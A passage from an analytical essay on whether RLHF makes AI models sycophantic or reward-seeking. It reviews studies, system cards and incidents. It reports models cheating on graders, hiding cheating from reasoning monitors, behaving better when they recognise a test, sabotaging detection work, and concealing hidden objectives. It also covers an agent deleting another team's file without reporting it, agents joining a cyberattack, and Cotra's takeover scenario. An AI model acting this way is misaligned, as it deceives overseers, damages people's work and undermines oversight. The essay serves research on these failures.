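| Abandoning correct answers | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Echoing opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protecting self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In every case, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its later score. Before any fine-tuning, the models abandoned correct answers even more often, between 59% and 78% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the increase on the advice test. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came when OLMo 3 was trained on automatically checked answers after its preference training.

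Yang and colleagues also looked for an activation pattern corresponding to sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset evoked it. In all three families, the preferred responses evoked it more than the rejected ones did, so the preference data contained some pressure toward sycophancy. But only OLMo 3's preference data was clearly more sycophantic on average than its fine-tuning data, and OLMo 3 was also the only model whose sycophancy increased on all three tests. With three models this could easily be a coincidence, but it is what the covariance account would predict.

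These results are strong evidence against the common claim that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. They don't rule out preference training as a cause in general. All three developers used DPO or a related method, which may change a model less than a long run of reinforcement learning against a reward model. A score of 91.8% also leaves little room for an increase. And much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had undergone preference training, so a new model could become sycophantic by imitating them. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence.

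Inappropriate agreement can increase without any training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. That is larger than every increase from preference training in the table except Tülu 3's 7.2 points on opinions, although the tests aren't directly comparable. Correcting only the preference data would probably leave much of the sycophancy in place.

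Sycophancy scores are also a poor substitute for the false approval rate. They measure whether a model gives in to the user, and a model could stop doing so while its remaining errors became harder to notice. Measuring the false approval rate requires raters who judge outputs without knowing the right answer, and someone who knows it to check their verdicts. Wen and colleagues did this for two tasks. Repeating it with a current model, a reward model with access to the evidence, and raters who have enough time would do more to settle the dispute than another sycophancy benchmark.

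## Whether the failures seen so far are mild and easy to notice

Leike's plan to find each failure and train it away works only if developers notice the failure before it does much damage. The plan is poorly suited to errors that raters approve of, because the people who should report them don't notice them. Other failures are easier to see, and how easy depends largely on where training went wrong.

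### Three sources of failure

Some failures come from rater errors, where people reward the wrong thing. Raters preferred a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, and hurried raters choose a tidy function that ignores leap years. Other failures come from reward-model errors, where people would have judged correctly but the reward model mispredicts their judgments. This happened when a policy began answering half of all questions with a list, although raters had shown no particular preference for lists.

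Training can also go wrong when every score is right, because a policy may learn a habit that earns high scores in training but leads to bad behavior elsewhere. This is a failure of generalization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand end. The agent had played well throughout training, so no training score could have shown that it wasn't looking for the coin.

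Some defenders of RLHF argue that reward-model errors hardly matter for catastrophic risk. Even a weak model can exploit these errors, so they appear early, when little is at stake. They are visible almost by definition, since a rater who saw the output would mark it down. They also make the product worse, so a company loses money until it fixes them. On this view, an exploitable reward model is mainly an efficiency problem, because the developer has to buy more labels or accept a model that is less useful but not dangerous.

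The gibberish that early reward models scored highly fits this description well, and so do the lists, which new comparisons would have corrected. But the argument depends on somebody looking at the outputs, which becomes less likely as agents do longer tasks with less supervision. It also depends on the policy staying otherwise unchanged when it exploits an error. And it doesn't cover rater errors, which a more accurate reward model would still reproduce.

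### What happens to the problems nobody sees

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes the opposing case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth thinks people will probably survive advanced AI if this process works for alignment, so most of the danger lies in cases where it doesn't. Hiding problems is one of the simplest ways to break the process, and he thinks RLHF hides them because training outputs to look good removes only the flaws people can see. He adds that customers will complain about visible flaws and companies will fix them without help from alignment researchers.

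A string of successful repairs can be misleading. Suppose a model has 80 obvious flaws and 20 subtle ones, and each round of testing and retraining finds and removes 90% of the obvious flaws and 5% of the subtle ones. The developer finds 73 flaws in the first round, 8 in the second and 2 in the third. About 17 flaws remain, almost all of them subtle, even though the falling counts make the work look nearly done. The model is still much better than it was, as the defenders argue.

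Wentworth's argument has more force if training also turns obvious flaws into subtle ones. If one in ten repairs to obvious flaws produced a subtle one, the developer would find almost the same numbers of flaws in each round, but about 24 subtle flaws would remain, more than at the start. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) saw something like this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had a second model read an agent's written reasoning during training and penalized the agent when it revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

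Beren Millidge replied in *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) that Wentworth treats the kind of world we live in as fixed, when our actions can strongly affect whether iteration works. Millidge also distrusts the alternative of solving alignment by reasoning in advance, because errors accumulate in long arguments that nobody checks against experience. If Millidge is right, hidden flaws are a reason to build better ways of finding them, and how well the existing ways have worked becomes important.

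### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail three days later. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers.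 OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

The model had passed most of its checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but those who gave a reason were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions.

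The A/B test suggests that this was mostly a rater error. The reward had favored answers that users would like, and users did like them. The test also measured approval, so it had the same flaw as the training signal. The expert testers did better because they compared the model's behavior with how they thought it should behave.

Within days of the update reaching everyone, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Defenders can fairly cite this as iterative repair working as intended, since the episode lasted less than a week and the company could reverse the update. But the rollback could not reverse what users had already done with the model's encouragement, such as quitting a job.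 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and neither account estimates how many of them acted on that encouragement.

OpenAI repaired GPT-4o quickly because the flattery was blatant. The sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues found in leading models is a subtler form of the same fault, and people in their experiments liked it. A version of GPT-4o that flattered users somewhat less might have passed the same checks and stayed in use for months. OpenAI sensibly promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The new test helps with sycophancy, but catching a different fault that users enjoy would again depend on somebody sensing that the model was slightly off.

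### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Earlier that month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The score came from a different model, which Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version" and small print beside a chart described as optimized for conversation. People who tried both versions noticed that they wrote differently, with the leaderboard version giving long, chatty answers full of emojis.

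LMArena, the organization that runs the site, responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human preferences. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

Some of the advertised score may have been luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. If all 27 had been equally good and each measured score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would have overstated its model's strength by about 20 points. Luck of that size can't explain a drop of 30 places, so the tuning probably mattered more.

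The episode came to light because there were two versions, and the one Meta released didn't match the advertised rank. Nobody exposed the tuned version by finding its answers wrong. Voters preferred those answers, as outsiders could see from the published comparisons. If Meta had released the tuned version, the ranking would have been accurate, and far fewer people would have asked whether the chatty style deserved second place.

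### How often agents cheat

Most of the newer evidence comes from agents, which work on a task over many steps before a program or another model grades the result. This evidence is more relevant to graders in general than to human preferences, because the score doesn't depend on whether a person likes the answer. It is still relevant to the defenders' claim that developers can see failures and fix them.

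On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on 17 safety benchmarks. In its reward-hacking benchmark, agents do ordinary tasks, and the score is the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate. Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%. The intervals around these scores are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%.

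Gray Swan counts other behavior besides tampering with a scorer as cheating. One agent, assigned to free space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

The range from 0.8% to 62.8% supports the defenders in one way, because it suggests that frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning. Some developers have evidently learned to reduce the kinds of cheating that testers look for. But a model's rate depends heavily on the test. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a different set of tasks, most of them built around a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two had tied on Gray Swan's benchmark.

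In one of these tasks, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line may also have hinted that shortcuts were unwelcome. Still, a model that cheats almost five times as often when the prompt doesn't mention a test could score far too well on a test it recognizes.

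Some of the cheating was hard to spot even for someone looking for it. At first, peralice thought the automatic grader was wrongly flagging Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's description of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the description differed slightly from those in the code, and that the differences mattered.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), by a security researcher at the company Dreadnode, reports a much larger gap between what quick and careful checks detect. It says earlier audits of a hacking benchmark called Cybench had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful ones. Kouremetis gave 23 tasks to 22 models under three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 records individually. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The average success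 rate was 41.5% with the cheats counted and 26.1% without them, and the cheating would not have been visible from the headline score alone. The audits covered different runs and probably different models, so part of the increase over the earlier audits may reflect more cheating rather than better detection.

Telling the models not to cheat reduced the overall cheating rate, from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest prompt. But four models cheated more after a warning, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. This is a small example of the pattern Wentworth describes, produced by a prompt rather than by training.

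Disagreement about what counts as cheating adds to the uncertainty. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), a version of OpenAI's Astra had to play chess in what the prompt described as an evaluation of its own ability. In all 20 attempts, it used a chess engine it found in its environment and didn't disclose this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "own ability" as the model's own thinking, the model didn't use the engine in any of five attempts. The model may have misunderstood an ambiguous rule, but that doesn't explain why it didn't mention the engine.

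### How much harm the known failures have done

The largest collection of complaints supports the view that most failures are mild. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model rated 79% of them as negligible or minor, 17% as significant, and 3.4% (121 reports) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Only 6% of the reports concern reward hacking and 9% sycophancy. The largest category is agents that did more than people asked.

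These reports are unverified, and they can't settle how easy failures are to notice, because people can report only the misbehavior they discover. Users complain about a deleted folder, but not about a subtly wrong analysis they believed. This is probably why the count for sycophancy is low, since people tend to enjoy flattery.

The worst case on record was severe. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, mainly to learn how a benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

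Even a cheat that somebody catches can do further harm if other agents see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else do so. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of the others. A developer who catches a cheat therefore also has to keep other agents from seeing it.

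### From cheating on tests to broader misbehavior

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to exploit a grader stays otherwise unchanged. They continued training a pretrained model on documents that described ways of cheating at programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used in real training and knew to be exploitable. One cheat was to make the program exit with a code that signals success before any test could fail.

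At the same point in training when the model learned to cheat, it began to do worse on all of the researchers' tests of misalignment, though training had not rewarded the other misbehavior. When it worked on code for a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it often reasoned privately about hostile aims and then gave a reassuring answer. The cheating alone would have been a mild and easily noticed failure of a grader, but it generalized to misbehavior that was neither mild nor easy to notice.

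The researchers then applied ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well on tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned on agent tasks. This result is probably the best experimental support for Wentworth's argument, because a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

Three remedies worked. The first was to stop the model from learning to cheat. The second was to make the safety training more varied, so that it included tasks like those on which the model misbehaved. The third was inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these environments. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The persona account predicts this, since cheating with permission is not a sign of a malicious character. Anthropic has since used the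 technique in training Claude.

The experiment shows what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often it does so, because the researchers chose exploitable environments and taught the model the cheats. They also detected the misalignment easily with their tests. Faisal mentions a follow-up that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models again learned to cheat during training and then misbehaved more seriously.

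Preventing cheating requires detecting it, so developers again face the problem of penalizing only what a monitor notices. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the penalty in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When their monitor flags a cheat, the model still learns from it, but only in a separate set of parameters that the researchers delete after training. Deleting these can also remove cheats that the monitor missed, presumably because the model stored similar habits in the same place. The researchers have tested this only on small models with simple monitors. If it works on large models, it would let developers repair some flaws they can't see.

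### Finding failures that raters cannot see

To reveal an error that raters approve of, developers need evidence from outside the ratings.

Developers could have experts recheck a random sample of approved outputs with far more time and better tools. If all 300 outputs in a sample are correct, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved outputs are wrong. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 are wrong would take about 30,000 checks, or some 15 years of full-time work for one expert at an hour per check. Rechecking is therefore a good way to find common errors, such as those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but it can't easily rule out rare and serious ones.

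Tasks with known answers are easier to check because a program can do it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, point out that most known cases of reward hacking were discovered only after the fact, in leading commercial models that are hard to study under controlled conditions. They adapted an older set of simple grid games for language models. In the original games, the agent sees one reward while the designers keep a second, hidden measure of how well it did, so the gap between the two can be measured exactly. The drawback is that a model may treat a grid game as a test because it looks like one.

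Developers can measure that effect by changing what the model believes about its situation and seeing whether its behavior changes. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal activations concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic published little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The direction isn't obvious, since a model that thinks a scenario is a game may be more willing to cheat. Without a measurement of the effect, an audit that finds no problems could mean either that the model is well behaved or that it behaved well because it recognized the test.

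Cheating can also distort measurements of a model's ability. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. The estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts, so any cheating it missed would have been counted as skill.

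A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it is reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale for the exploit. A monitor that relied on such statements would have missed the other 28%, and Baker and colleagues' experiment suggests that training a model against the monitor would increase that share.

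Later consequences are harder to fake. A person can report a month afterward whether the advice worked, and a company can count how many of an agent's changes its engineers had to undo. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help with flattery people come to regret, but the feedback comes too late for irreversible decisions, and people don't always learn that the advice was bad.

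Investigators can also look inside the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit a list of reward-model errors and conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams, who knew nothing about this training, to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model as an ordinary customer would, failed.

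## Whether models come to aim at the evaluator's approval

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built a model that pursued reward. If ordinary training also produces such models, failures become much harder to find and fix, because a model that acts to please its grader will behave well wherever it expects to be graded.

### Habits that earn reward and behavior that aims at it

Suppose that training against hurried raters produces two policies that give identical answers to the training prompts, including the tidy function that ignores leap years. The first writes this way out of habit, acquired because such answers scored well. The second predicts that raters will read for a few minutes without running anything, and writes what will please them. If both are then told that a program will test the function on intervals that include 29 February, the first still writes tidy code that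 miscounts. The second fixes the bug, but it has no reason to keep fixing it once the tests are gone.

Training can reward a policy that is not itself reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor watching the model in use. The robot hand that fooled its raters was not reward-seeking by this definition, because it had no concept of a rater. A model can also hack a reward without seeking it, for instance by skipping difficult tests out of habit, and a reward-seeking model may never hack anything if it expects good behavior to score well.

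Penalizing the leap-year bug also affects the two policies differently. It weakens the first policy's habit, but it may teach the second only that someone checks for this bug.

### Why a capable model might learn to please its grader

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks, until Alex can do scientific research on its own. She expects Alex to understand its own training very well, because it would read about machine learning, help with machine learning work, and learn from many ratings what people look for. She compares Alex to a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grades.

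Raters make systematic mistakes, so telling the truth sometimes scores worse than telling them what they believe. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church in the 1400s training Alex, a hypothetical model that has worked out that the Earth goes around the Sun. She concludes that training would push Alex toward "playing the training game", which means making its behavior look as desirable as possible and knowingly disregarding what people intended whenever that raises its score. More thoughtful raters, trick questions and penalties for lying would change which behavior scores best, but Alex would still try to look as desirable as possible to its raters.

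Cotra adds that an honest model can at best match the reward of a model that deceives when doing so raises its reward. Suppose deceit earns an extra reward of δ in a share f of training situations. A model that deceives only in those situations gets an average reward f · δ higher than an honest model's. If f is zero, the two models get the same reward, so the reward still doesn't favor the honest one.

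The advantage may be very small, however. If deceit earns 2 extra points in one situation out of 1,000, it raises the average by 0.002. This calculation assumes that Alex never misjudges its grader, but Højmark and colleagues note that current models sometimes wrongly conclude that a grader is present or misjudge what it rewards. If such mistakes lose half a point once in 100 situations, they would lower the average by 0.005, and honesty would earn more overall. More capable models should make fewer of these mistakes, though, and Cotra thinks it would be rash to expect that training powerful enough to produce Alex would still favor a strategy that predictably earns less.

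Her forecast of disaster assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that human feedback on diverse tasks is enough to build them, and that developers take only basic safety measures. She makes these assumptions to see what would happen without special precautions. While people remain in control, she expects mostly the small manipulations that employees and politicians already practice. The danger comes later, when millions of copies of Alex do research that nobody can follow and seizing control of the reward becomes the best way to get it. Punishing an early, failed attempt would probably teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

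Cotra doesn't think Alex has to want reward to try to take control from humans. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people want companionship, money and prestige. Alex might similarly end up with goals other than reward, and most goals are easier to pursue without human control.

### Why reward need not become the goal

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, used the same comparison with evolution in 2022 to argue that reward is not what a trained agent optimizes. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but that is not what people want most, so in his view selecting for something does not always produce a creature that wants it.

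In Turner's account, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and drop it in the can. The robot may eventually understand what the button does, but no reward has strengthened a plan to press it. A robot that cares about trash would also want to avoid pressing the button, because doing so would make it care about the button instead.

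Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The video game agent that ran past the coin had learned to pursue something that always accompanied reward in training.

He claims only that training won't produce an agent that would reliably rather get reward without finishing the task than finish it without reward. In 2025 he argued that most reported reward hacking does not contradict this, because a model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended way to meet a specification and hasn't tried to control the reward signal. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of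 33,000 trials.

But Turner also withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, and so would start thinking about it too late for it to become the system's main motive. Language models, however, learn about reward, graders and AI training from their pretraining text. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

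This concession makes much of the disagreement a matter of measurement. If a model sometimes reasons about what the grader will reward, and doing so raises its score, training should make that reasoning more frequent. This could happen without the model meeting Turner's strict definition. Some of his readers think models such as OpenAI's o3 aim to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what training rewards than to what the user meant.

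### How to measure the grader gap

A model's written reasoning is some evidence of what it aims at. In one test, a user asked an o3 checkpoint saved late in training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. On tests designed to provoke such behavior, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in 39% to 42%, so some of the actions came without written reasoning about graders.

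Stating a grader's preference in the prompt is also an unreliable test, because models recognize that they are being tested. When a user and a grader wanted different styles, GPT-5.5 decided that it was being tested and followed the user. That could mean that it cares about users, or that it thought siding with them would score best.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety research organization Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed before testing them. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages in which OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards some feature of code, such as double quotation marks, while another authority prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. The documents described only what each authority wanted and never showed a model acting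 on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, define the result as

grader gap = R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f)

Here G is the grader, D is the other authority, and R is how often the model's outputs show feature f. If the model uses double quotes 70% of the time when the grader wants them and 30% of the time when the other authority wants them, the gap is 40 percentage points.

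The setup needs the second authority because an early version without it failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain style, inferred that the leadership must want to obey EU law, and adopted the style. A model that aims to please users could similarly infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. A direct conflict between what users like and what the grader rewards rules out that explanation.

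A gap in percentage points understates changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate R has little room to move, so the researchers mainly report the difference in log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), between the two copies.

### What happened to o3 during training

They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3's capabilities, without safety training. They used three choices of coding style and four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law), which required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. On average across 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of the other authorities grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while the gaps among the other three stayed comparatively flat. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

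A preference for double quotes is harmless, so the researchers ran a second experiment about honesty. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model made the promise and broke it. The last column is calculated from the two rates.

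| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost 70. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

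The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so its behavior changed because it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. The documents that gave it this belief also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, but the model still mostly kept its promise. This is partly reassuring about current training, because a grader that reliably rewarded honesty would get it from this model, though only for as long as the model expected such a grader.

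Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the rising gap, including longer reasoning and better memory of the documents, and concluded that none adequately accounts for it. If later checkpoints simply remembered the documents better, an existing slight preference for the grader could have more effect on their behavior. Gaps near zero would stay near zero, so the flat results for the other authorities can't rule out this explanation by themselves.

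### Testing the method on models with known aims

The researchers also tested whether the method could identify a preference they had trained into a model. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. The copy trained to please graders, for example, favored them over users by 81 points. But on the other three tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to the copy rather than the method, because the original model already favored the grader and this copy had learned its new preference least well. That is plausible, since the copy's preferences had moved toward users, but it means the size of a single gap is less reliable than a change between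 two versions of a model.

Two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, provided a more independent check, since Højmark and colleagues had no part in the training. Redwood had used reinforcement learning on coding tasks until the models learned to pass by editing the test files. In one comparison of coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the other model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to hack more thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so learning to cheat in one way seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

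### How far the result applies to human feedback

The o3 run rewarded task results, not human preferences, so the study doesn't show that RLHF makes models seek approval. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to vary with the setting. A model trained on human ratings might think about its raters mainly in conversation, and a model trained on code might think about graders mainly when coding. Nobody has yet published the same measurement for successive checkpoints of a preference-training run, which would be the most direct test of Cotra's argument.

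It is also unclear how much safety training would change the result. The o3 checkpoints had none, and no customer ever used them. But the original gpt-oss-120b had safety training before its release, and its gap was still 33 points in the comparison above. The o3 trend comes from one run of one model family, and the tests were mostly short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the method had failed. They also doubt that the method will keep working, because future models may notice that their beliefs were planted.

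The gap also doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or uses it to get something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The difference matters most when nobody is grading, because a model with another goal can then start to pursue it, while one that only wants approval has nothing to aim at. Researchers who have discussed o3's reasoning disagree about which kind it resembles. Some argue that a model with a hidden long-term goal wouldn't reveal itself through crude hacks. Others reply that companies rarely respond to such hacks with expensive retraining, so the model would risk little. Much of the late checkpoint's reasoning consists of convoluted guesses about what its testers want it to think, which fits almost any interpretation.

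### A model that acts on what it has read about reward models

The model built by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues is closer to human feedback, because it learned to get high scores from a reward model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the original method and repeat it with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Both teams first trained a model on invented documents describing about 50 quirks that reward models supposedly favor, such as film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and reminders to vote. They then trained it to exploit all but five of these quirks.

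Both models also learned to exploit quirks from the held-out group. Training had never rewarded those, so the models must have learned about them from the documents. This looks like reward-seeking by the definition above, since beliefs about the grader shaped the behavior. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to do everything on the list, regardless of why the items were there. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that was active both when their model exploited a quirk and when it read the documents, but that would be expected under either explanation.

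According to the documents, reward models also give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in RLHF shaped the model's behavior. Hiding the objective was therefore another way to earn reward, and both teams trained their models directly to do it. Before this last stage, the Llama model had explained photosynthesis, recommended some documentaries, and then told a curious user that reward models score such recommendations highly. Afterward, it told the same user that the recommendations were simply valuable. Automated questioning almost never got it to confess, even when the questioner knew what it was hiding.

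The experiment shows that a language model can use knowledge about reward models to exploit them, and can learn not to admit it. The researchers supplied the knowledge, the incentive and the training in concealment, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF would produce this behavior. But ordinary models can easily acquire some of this knowledge, because their pretraining data includes real research on the biases of raters and reward models.

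### What recent system cards report

The best public evidence about commercial models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, early training snapshots of the model speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

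Højmark and colleagues caution that grader awareness isn't the same as reward-seeking. A student can know an essay will be graded and still write what they believe. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes a similar distinction. Most of the awareness it reports seemed to be a passive belief that grading would happen, though in some cases the model appeared to act deliberately to satisfy the grader. The awareness was concentrated in coding environments that were easy to exploit, and it grew during training.

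Anthropic also tested whether this grader awareness affects behavior by suppressing the corresponding activation patterns while the model worked. The model earned less reward in training environments, so the awareness had been helping it score. The changes in behavior were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no large increase in bad behavior. The patterns were also weaker in ordinary use than in training. When Anthropic made the training environments look more like ordinary use, some of the same habits changed considerably while grader awareness fell only modestly, so the awareness explains at most part of these habits.

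## Whether critiques, training and time can make raters reliable enough

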